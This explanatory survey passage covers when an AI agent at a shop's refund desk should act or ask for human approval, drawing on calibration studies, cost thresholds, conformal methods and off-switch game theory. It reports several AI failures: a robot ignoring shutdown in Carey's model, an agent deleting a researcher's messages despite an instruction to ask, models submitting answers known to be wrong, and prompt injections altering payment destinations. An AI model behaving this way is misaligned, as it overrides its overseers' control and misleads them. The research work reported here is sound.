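An automatic reviewer can estimate the probability that the proposal is right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 long programming tasks. Each reviewer used the same underlying model as the agent that wrote the code, and could read the files but not run them.

| Model | Average estimate after review | Actual success rate | AUROC |
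|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewers were overconfident and hardly better than chance at telling good code from bad. Estimates that the models made before any work began ranked the tasks slightly better, perhaps because seeing a plausible-looking solution raises a model's confidence, but the differences were within the margin of error.

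Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per case. With Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for failed solutions than for successful ones, though this difference was not statistically significant either. With GPT, they fell about equally for both, so the new prompt added no information. Platt scaling of GPT's original estimates improved calibration more, cutting the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling did not change the ranking, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58 and the result was close to Lin and colleagues' calibrated but uninformative estimator.

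A reviewer is least useful when it has the same gaps in knowledge as the agent. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a finding that models judging answers without a reference answer agree with human experts mainly on questions the models could have answered themselves. The shop could therefore give its reviewer evidence the agent did not have, such as the courier's delivery record. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own, so the shop should also present the proposal as someone else's work.

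### A predictor trained on past errors

With enough checked cases, the shop can train a small statistical model to combine these signals. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post breaks the rules and the system can refer its decision to a human.

Their predictor used features derived from token probabilities, such as the gap between the two most likely labels, along with the model's stated confidence and two flags. The model could raise these flags instead of answering yes or no, one for insufficient evidence and one for an unclear policy. Ridge regression (a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small) then used these features to estimate the probability that the model's decision was correct.

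The data came from 1,680 English texts, many with several labels, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The training sets had about 3,500 text cases and 800 video cases. On text, the predictor ranked decisions better than token probabilities alone for all seven models tested. The largest gain was for GPT-4o-mini, whose AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93. Results on video were mixed, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

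Bachar and colleagues did not compare the predictor with stated confidence alone, so how much it improves on asking the model for its confidence is unknown. Removing stated confidence from the predictor's features raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so it added useful information beyond the token probabilities.

For GPT-4o-mini on text, the predictor escalated 148 decisions, compared with 331 for the best token-probability method. The published scores imply that these included 105 of the 150 errors in the test set, compared with 117 for the token-probability method. The reported expected cost fell from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every decision. But the comparison with $127 counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because the $127 already includes the loss from that error and the cost formula subtracts the loss when a reviewer catches it. If the company pays once for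 each review and once for each missed error, and a review costs 64% as much as an error, as in the study, the predictor saves about 43% compared with the token-probability method but only about 7% compared with trusting every decision.

Such a predictor costs little to run, but collecting the errors to train it is expensive. At the refund desk, 21 of the 500 checked decisions were wrong. At that rate, clerks would have to check about 3,600 refunds to find 150 errors, which would cost about $10,700.

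### Tasks with many steps

A refund takes a few steps, but other tasks take dozens, and estimates for single steps are not enough to calculate the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has ten steps, each 95% likely to go right, and one failure ruins the result. If failures are independent, the task succeeds 60% of the time. If all ten steps fail on the same difficult cases, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no two steps fail on the same case, it succeeds only 50% of the time. The step estimates are perfectly calibrated in all three situations. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step example, and add that agents sometimes notice and repair a failed step, which also invalidates the calculation.

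Asking about the whole task avoids the multiplication, but the answers have been poor so far. Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates partway through and found that GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell as the work went on, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barkan, Black and Sourbut in which every model tested was overconfident on programming tasks.

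*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates confidence from the record of all the steps instead of only the last one. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to output a confidence c at each step, with a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success, so overstating confidence lowers it.

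In tests on recorded runs in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this came from knowing how far along the run was, since a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored about 0.8. In a separate experiment with live household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That would help more with deciding whether to ask for approval before work begins than with deciding when to stop an agent midway.

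### Unfamiliar cases and disputed answers

Calibration is measured on past cases, and the next one may be different. If the shop starts selling second-hand phones, its table of kettle and sofa refunds cannot show whether a 97% estimate for a phone is right. Trained predictors are especially vulnerable to this kind of change. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* found that a predictor trained on one set of questions did much worse on another, while average token probability held up better because it depends on the model's output, not on earlier questions. The shop can require approval for every phone refund until it has checked enough of them to make a new table.

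Estimating how likely the agent is to be right is harder when people disagree about the right answer. Suppose two clerks decide whether to accept returns of kettles used daily for three weeks, and they agree in only 90% of cases. When they disagree, a yes-or-no proposal can match only one of them. Even a perfect agent would therefore match a clerk's decision at most 95% of the time on average, so an estimate of 97% would be too high.

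Models sometimes escalate cases that involve this kind of doubt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and the models escalated between 68% and 100% of them. But the shop can't tell from a low estimate alone whether the photograph or the policy is unclear. The two flags in Bachar and colleagues' system separate these cases. The shop needs a better photograph in the first case and the manager's decision on how much use is too much in the second.

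## Setting the threshold for asking

The shop sets its threshold by comparing what it expects to lose if the agent acts with what it pays if the agent asks. Call the calibrated trust estimate p. A refund that the agent pays without review is wrong with probability 1 − p, and each wrong refund costs $60, so acting costs (1 − p) × $60 on average. Asking costs $3, as long as the clerk always gives the right answer. Asking is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × $60 is more than $3, or, rearranged, when

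p < 1 − review cost / error cost = 1 − 3/60 = 0.95

Recalibration lowered the agent's confidence in the kettle refund from 88% to 80%. If the agent paid the refund without review, the shop would lose $12 on average, so a $3 review is worthwhile. At 97% confidence, the expected loss would be $1.80, and the review would cost more than it saves.

The rule is much older than AI agents. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described it for pattern-recognition systems that can "reject" a case instead of classifying it. Chow had already derived it in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general version, in which a system abstains when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining.

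DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju applied the rule to LLM agents and proved that, if the estimates are calibrated and the costs are fixed, no other threshold has a lower expected cost. They also found that models' own thresholds differ widely. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. The shop should therefore calculate the threshold itself instead of leaving it to the model.

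### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) added a third option. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing. Each option has one value if the user wants to schedule a meeting and another if not, so its expected value plotted against the probability is a straight line. The program picks the option whose line is highest at the estimated probability. This usually gives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

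The agent at the refund desk has a similar choice if it can also close a claim without paying. Suppose closing a valid claim costs the shop $30 in lost business, and let p be the probability that the customer is owed the money. Paying costs (1 − p) × $60 on average, closing costs p × $30, and asking costs $3. Closing is cheapest when p is below 10%, asking when p is between 10% and 95%, and paying when p is above 95%. If asking cost more than $20, it would never be the cheapest option.

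The 10% figure also follows from the basic rule. A wrong refusal costs $30, so the threshold for refusing a claim is 1 − 3/30 = 90% confidence that it is invalid, which is the same as a 10% chance that it is valid. Each kind of action needs a threshold based on its own error cost.

Horvitz's thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. The threshold falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come. LookOut let users set the two thresholds directly, but Horvitz points out that doing so implies a judgement about how much harm each kind of mistake does. A manager who picks 90% for refunds because it sounds safe is in effect assuming that a wrong refund costs $30.

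### Reviewers who miss mistakes

So far the clerk has always been right. Suppose instead that the clerk stops only a share h of the wrong refunds (the catch rate) but never refuses a correct one. Asking now costs the $3 review plus the errors that get past the clerk, which come to (1 − p) × (1 − h) × $60 on average. It is cheaper than acting when

p < 1 − review cost / (h × error cost)

If the clerk catches half the mistakes, the threshold falls from 95% to 90%. If the clerk catches 13.6% of them, it falls to about 63%. A review costs $3 whether or not the clerk notices anything, but a weaker clerk prevents fewer losses, so an error has to be more likely before the review pays for itself. If the clerk catches 5% or less, a review never saves more than it costs.

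Such low catch rates are plausible. In Yan's experiment, the people who had written their own rules refused only a third of the overreaching requests that reached them.

Refunds above a low threshold can still be risky. At a trust estimate of 70%, an unreviewed refund costs the shop $18 on average. Sending it to a clerk who catches 13.6% of mistakes costs $18.55, so under the rule the agent pays without asking, but both options are bad. The shop would do better to improve the review, for example by giving the clerk the courier's delivery record. If that raised the catch rate to 50%, asking would cost $12.

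Real reviews have two more costs. The $3 includes an ordinary wait, but a request that sits overnight may annoy the customer and cost the shop another $2, even if the refund was correct. Clerks also refuse some refunds they should have approved. Let d be the cost of the extra delay, w the share of correct proposals that the clerk wrongly refuses, and F the cost of each wrongful refusal. The agent should then ask when

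p < (h × error cost − review cost − d) / (h × error cost + w × F)

When w and d are zero, this formula is the same as the previous one. The table uses $30 for F, the same value as for closing a valid claim.

| The clerk | Threshold | Kettle refund at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every mistake | 95% | Ask |
| Catches half | 90% | Ask |
| Catches half and wrongly refuses 5% of correct refunds | 86% | Ask |
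| Catches half, and requests wait overnight | 83% | Ask |
| Catches half, with both of these problems | 79% | Pay |
| Catches 13.6% | 63% | Pay |

The formulas treat the catch rate as fixed, but it may not be. A blurred photograph that leaves the agent unsure will also make the clerk's job harder. A higher threshold can also add to approval fatigue.

### Biased estimates

The threshold works as intended only if p is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider an agent whose estimates are all too high by the same amount, μ. It behaves like an agent with accurate estimates and a threshold lower by μ. If the estimates are 5 points too high, a 95% threshold works like a 90% one. If they are 3 points too low, the threshold works like a 98% one, and clerks review refunds that the agent should have paid. The expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

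In the shop's calibration test, refunds that the agent rated at 95% to 97% were right only 92% of the time. About 100 of the day's 1,000 refunds fall in this group. Without recalibration, the agent would pay them all and make 8 mistakes, which would cost $480. A clerk who caught every mistake could have reviewed the whole group for $300.

Raising the threshold by a fixed amount would not fix this, because the bias differs between groups of refunds. Even recalibrated estimates will be imperfect. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, also found that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The shop could do the same for each type of case.

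### Asking partway through a long task

An agent that spends an hour investigating a disputed order could ask at any point along the way. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derived a rule for a similar problem, in which a small model can hand its task to a stronger one before finishing. The rule uses these quantities:

- t is the current step, and T is the last one.
- B_t is the probability, given the evidence up to step t, that the small model's finished answer will be right.
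- q is the probability that the stronger model would get it right.
- κ (kappa) is the cost of each further step by the small model.
- γ (gamma) is the one-off cost of handing over.
- L is the cost of a wrong final answer.

Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L on average. Carrying on to the end costs (T − t)κ + (1 − B_t)L. The small model should therefore hand over when

B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

If the stronger model is always right and no steps remain, this reduces to the basic rule, 1 − γ/L. The rule is Bayesian because the system updates B_t with new evidence from each step.

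This version ignores the possibility of taking one more step and then deciding. To include it, Shaikh works backwards from the end. Let V_t(b) be the lowest expected remaining cost at step t when B_t equals b. At the last step, the choice is between handing over and answering:

V_T(b) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, (1 − b)L}

At each earlier step, the choice is between handing over and paying for one more step:

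V_t(b) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1})]}

Here E is the average over what the next step might reveal. Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold on B_t, but the threshold can change from step to step.

In a simulation with 40 cheap steps, the simple rule started with a threshold of about 0.83. The small model's initial chance of success was 0.60, so the rule handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. The full rule kept its threshold below 0.1 until the last step, because waiting another step cost little and often showed whether the small model would succeed. It handed over 40% of tasks in total, compared with 68% for the simple rule. It also got more tasks right (96.0% instead of 93.4%) at lower cost.

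Shaikh also tested two real models on 257 programming tasks, of which they solved 62.3% and 80.9% on their own. Handing tasks from the smaller model to the larger one midway raised the smaller model's 62.3% to 74.7%, with about 30% less generated text than waiting for the smaller model to finish every task. But the 30% figure treats words from both models as equally expensive. The test also used a constant threshold, so the full rule remains untested on real models.

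The rule needs two changes to fit human approval. First, the term (T − t)κ mostly drops out, because a stronger model takes over the task and saves the small model its remaining steps, while a clerk who approves a proposal hands the task back to the agent. Second, q becomes B_t + (1 − B_t)h, because the chance of a right outcome also depends on the agent's proposal. These changes turn the simple rule into the earlier formula for an imperfect reviewer.

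Waiting to ask still has value, as long as the agent's next steps do no harm. It makes sense to check the courier's record before asking about the kettle, but the agent has to ask before it pays.

Poor estimates can undo these gains. In another simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the tasks that were going to fail look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model handed tasks over less often because those failures looked safe.

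### Fixing an error rate instead

A company that can't put a price on errors can limit how often they happen. If it has a limited number of reviewers, it might also fix the share of cases that the agent handles alone. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the agent acts when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. The approaches differ only in how the company sets the threshold.

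*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that use checked cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that used it, called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options a probability.

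The researchers used 400 scenarios with known right answers to set a probability cutoff for keeping an option on the list. To keep the right option on the list 85% of the time, for example, they find the probability that the model gave the right option in each scenario and choose a cutoff that about 85% of these probabilities reach, with a small correction for sample size. If the cutoff is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay on the list and the robot asks. If only one option is left, the robot acts. For tasks with several steps, the researchers set the cutoff using the lowest probability that the model gave to a right option in each sequence.

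The guarantee covers the share of tasks that the robot and the human get right together. It assumes that new scenarios come from the same source as the 400, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. It also assumes that the human always answers correctly, which would not be true of a clerk who misses half the mistakes.

A system can also meet its target by asking for help often. A robot arm sorting toy food with a 75% target got 76% of its plans right, compared with 41% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. In the kitchen tasks, the weaker GPT-3.5 reached the 85% target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

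Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied a related method to agents that operate phones. A separate model scores the risk of each tap or keystroke, and the agent carries out only those below a threshold. The system sets this threshold as permissively as it can while keeping

(harmful actions that would have run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of checked cases and α (alpha) is the chosen limit. The shop could use the same formula on its 500 checked refunds. With a limit of 1%, it can tolerate four wrong payments, since 5/501 is just under 1%. The refunds that the agent rated at 98% or more contain exactly four, so the agent pays those and escalates the rest. With a limit of 2%, it could also pay the refunds rated 95% to 97%, because the two groups together contain eight errors.

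The formula limits errors as a share of all proposals, including the ones the agent escalates. If an agent makes 1,000 proposals, acts on 100 without asking and gets 10 of those wrong, its error rate is 1% by the formula but 10% among the actions it took alone. So a 1% limit doesn't guarantee that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, although Feng, Du and colleagues describe it that way.

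The guarantee also assumes that the checked cases and the new ones are *exchangeable*, which roughly means they come in the same mix and their order doesn't matter. On MobileRisk, an outside benchmark, CORA caught 76% of unsafe cases but flagged 54% of safe ones.

An overall limit on errors can hide failures in rare but dangerous cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which text from an email or web page changes part of an agent's tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. Destination fields, which set where an action goes, made up about 12% of all fields in the tests, so a 1% limit on errors across all fields could allow errors in about 8% of destination fields. On one benchmark, a system with a 10% overall limit let through errors in 2.9% of fields, but these included every destination field that the attackers had targeted.

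Rahman and colleagues recommend a separate limit for each type of field. The shop could likewise set a separate limit for second-hand phones. If phones make up 2% of refunds, a 1% overall limit would allow half of the phone refunds to be wrong. But n checked cases can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit for phones needs at least 99 checked phone refunds, with no errors among those the agent would pay.

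*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses what happens when the model or the cases change after calibration. In their example, a hospital updates its model every week and allows errors in at most 5% of the answers it releases. The method keeps a running statistical test for each possible threshold and uses the most permissive one with enough evidence behind it. With high probability, the error rate among released answers stays near the limit at all times, with a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. The proof requires any drift in the model's behaviour to stay within set bounds.

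The method depends on an automatic check that marks every answer right or wrong, such as a rule about drug doses, and the refund desk doesn't have one.

### If the $60 is wrong

The cost-based rule relies on the shop's $60 estimate, which could be wrong. The shop might have left out the fraud that a wrong refund encourages, or counted losses it would have recovered. Suppose the true figure could be as low as $20 or as high as $180. The table applies each figure to a day of 1,000 refunds, using the recalibrated estimates (800 refunds at 99%, 100 at 92%, 60 at 80% and 40 at 65%).

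| Error cost | Threshold if clerks catch everything | Refunds to review | Threshold if clerks catch half | Refunds to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 85% | 100 | 70% | 40 |
| $60 | 95% | 200 | 90% | 100 |
| $180 | 98.3% | 200 | 96.7% | 200 |

If clerks made no mistakes, the shop would review the same 200 refunds at any error cost between $37.50 and $300. The range is wide because the agent is either very sure or clearly doubtful about most refunds, so a rough estimate of the error cost is enough if it falls within that range. A shop with many refunds near the threshold would need a more accurate estimate.

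The guess matters more when clerks catch only half the mistakes. If the shop assumes $60 and the true cost is $20, it wastes about $60 a day on unnecessary reviews. If the true cost is $180, it loses about $420 a day by reviewing too few refunds. When the shop is unsure, it should use the average of the possible costs, not the middle one. If $20, $60 and $180 are equally likely, the average is about $87. That puts the threshold at 93%, so clerks review 200 refunds instead of 100.

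Setting an error rate still requires this judgement. With the 2% limit, the agent pays some refunds that have only a 92% chance of being right. If clerks catch every error, paying those refunds without asking makes sense only when a wrong refund costs less than $37.50.

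## Making the agent stop and ask

A threshold protects the shop only if something stops the agent when a refund falls below it. The gate can make the comparison, or the shop can tell the agent the threshold and rely on the agent to stop. Relying on the agent is simpler and could also cover doubts that no programmer foresaw, but it works only if the agent asks when it should.

### The incentive to wait

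*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine that serves a person has a reason to let that person stop it. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once, announce the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Let U be the action's value to the person, which is negative if the action does harm. The robot's goal is to make U as high as possible, but it is unsure what U is. If the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, the robot's options have these values:

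- Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over what the robot believes.
- Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person turns every negative result into zero.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a correct refund is worth $10 to the shop in goodwill, a wrong one costs $60, and the agent is 90% sure a refund is correct. Paying at once is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $60 = $3 on average. Waiting for the clerk's approval is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, because the clerk stops the wrong refunds. The $6 difference is the average loss the clerk prevents, 0.1 × $60, so it doesn't depend on what a correct refund is worth.

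In the game, the clerk's time is free. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the main conclusions depend on this assumption. If a review costs $3, waiting is worth $6 at 90% confidence, which is still more than acting is worth. At 97%, acting is worth $7.90 and waiting only $6.70. The two are equal at 95%, so adding the review cost replaces "always wait" with the shop's threshold rule.

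The person also has to answer sensibly. A clerk who approved half of all refunds at random would make waiting worth $1.50, less than the $3 from acting, even if the review were free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that its incentive to wait is

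σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the person's probability of allowing an action rises with its value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has the most reason to wait when it is uncertain and its supervisor is discerning. In the paper's main model of human error, mistakes become much rarer as the stakes rise. This may overestimate a clerk who approves requests out of habit and could miss a $900 mistake as easily as a $15 one.

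### When the incentive fails

An overconfident agent has too little reason to wait. Suppose it is 99% sure that a refund is right when the true probability is 90%. It expects $9.30 from paying and $6.90 from asking, so it pays, and the shop ends up $3 worse off on average than if the agent had asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so making the agent doubt everything is not a solution either. They also acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn about U might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

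*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a mistake in the agent's goal can remove the incentive altogether. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values from what the person does. Carey's robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count certain losses as gains. The faulty robot ignores an instruction to shut down because it expects to gain by carrying on, whatever it believes about the person's wishes. In 5% of all cases, the person loses 50 points because of this, which is enough to make the game's expected result negative.

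Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown instruction raises the person's expected result to 0.9 points, but only if the robot cannot avoid situations in which the person can give that instruction.

Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Asking every time scores 1 point on average. The best policy scores 1.75 points. Under it, the assistant runs code for the older system without asking, because at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks before running code for the newer system, because that code could crash the computer.

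The refund clerk is in the user's position if the agent has seen the customer's photograph and she hasn't. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, letting the user make every decision loses no value. If the assistant can pass on only part of it, then under the best policy it sometimes asks less often than it would if it could pass on nothing.

### What training rewards

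A language model doesn't normally work through these calculations before it acts. Its habits come largely from training, which may reward it for carrying on. Suppose a training exercise gives 1 point for a correctly finished task and nothing for a wrong result or for stopping to ask. Acting then earns p points on average, where p is the chance of being right, so it scores higher than asking even when p is tiny. If a wrong action lost k points instead, acting would score higher only when p was above k / (k + 1). To teach a 95% threshold, the penalty would have to be 19 points.

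Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the incentive to proceed without justification "compliance bias". They argue that current evaluation practice builds in this incentive, because a benchmark that counts only finished tasks cannot distinguish an agent that correctly paused from one that silently failed. In a related finding from mathematics, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that standard reinforcement fine-tuning could reduce how often models declined to answer unanswerable questions by more than 80%.

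### How often models ask

Coding agents such as Claude Code can already ask their users questions, but the model decides when to ask. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make that decision. They took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One database task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Many of the gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work.

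The agent can question a language model that plays the human. If a question targets one of the gaps, the model supplies the missing information, and otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5% of the time without this help.

They scored the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolved. The score is

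Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolved four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would have 80% recall but 8% precision, giving it an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The next table gives each model's Ask-F1 and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries, told everything | Queries, must ask | Ask-F1 | Software, told everything | Software, must ask | Ask-F1 |
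|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The models could do most of the tasks when they had all the information. Their success rate dropped steeply when information was missing, partly because one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks.

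The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task, although the tasks had nearly four gaps on average. They mostly carried on with a wrong assumption. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad or badly aimed. Claude sometimes found the problem but did nothing about it. In 8 of the 20 database failures where it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

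These results may not hold for newer models. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, compared with GPT-5.4's 1.3%, although its success rate across both kinds of task was only 29%.

### Asking for permission

HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice missing facts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) also tests whether they notice missing permission. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs designed to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

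The ten models reacted most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the user hadn't, the share of trials in which the models acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model. Making the action irreversible lowered that share by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, so the shop should keep its rule about mass emails instead of expecting the agent to be careful with them.

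Three computer science students judged the same scenarios. When most of them would have stopped, the models went ahead in 20% to 59% of trials. But the students often disagreed with one another, and agreement with them turned out to be a weak test. A simple rule Pochampally wrote to look for certain words and phrases matched the students more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet the rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded to 46% to 71% of them.

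Pochampally then turned the scenarios from 48 of these cases into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but stopped to ask the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

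The cause is unclear because several conditions changed at once. The models had to construct an action instead of being shown one, they answered in a different format, and their instructions did not mention permission. Some models may have found a safer action that needed no approval. Even so, the shop should test its agent by giving it refunds to process, because asking it which refunds would need approval could make it look more careful than it is.

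### Stopping partway through

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

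On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They were no more careful when a mistake would have consequences. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, and in 61.8% of tasks that only called for information.

Timing was part of the problem. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information.

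More capable models were not reliably better at stopping. Newer Claude and Gemini models got better at it, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at it as they got better at completing tasks. A team that upgrades its agent therefore needs to test again whether it stops when it should.

### Written rules and stated costs

A written rule is the easiest remedy, and it often works very well. Pochampally gave three models cases in which a written policy settled whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged across the "act" and "ask" cases, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. The models also made no mistakes on 17 retail decisions adapted from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Much of their poor performance elsewhere may therefore come from instructions that don't make clear when to ask.

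An agent that scores well on short test cases may still disobey instructions in longer work. In Yan's account, the agent that deleted a safety researcher's messages also had an explicit instruction to ask first.

Rules also leave ordinary refunds to the trust estimate. For those, the shop could tell the agent what reviews and errors cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models without this information had widely differing thresholds for escalating when told how accurate a prediction was likely to be. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the threshold was over 100%, meaning the line fitted to their choices implied they would escalate more than half their cases even at perfect accuracy. Size was a poor guide to a model's threshold, which was 56% for the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models and 81% for the larger.

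They then set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for escalating, which makes 75% the correct threshold. The table shows how often two models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated as well | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs | 61.9% | 73.2% |
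| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Each model did best with both. With reasoning alone, Qwen made more accurate predictions but escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. The reasoning tests used only 50 scenarios per condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

Even the best result is unimpressive for this task. The prompt contained the accuracy figure, so once the costs were known, the model only had to compare that figure with 75%, which one line of code would do correctly in every case.

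### Training a model to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on worked examples that showed how to multiply the error rate by the ratio of error cost to review cost, and to escalate if the result was above 1. For the kettle refund, the calculation would be 20% × 20 = 4, so the agent should ask. The trained model chose correctly nearly 100% of the time, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

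Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When errors cost four times as much as reviews, the choice depends heavily on the exact figure, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The fine-tuning had taught it how to use a trust estimate but not how to produce one, so the shop would still need the calibration work.

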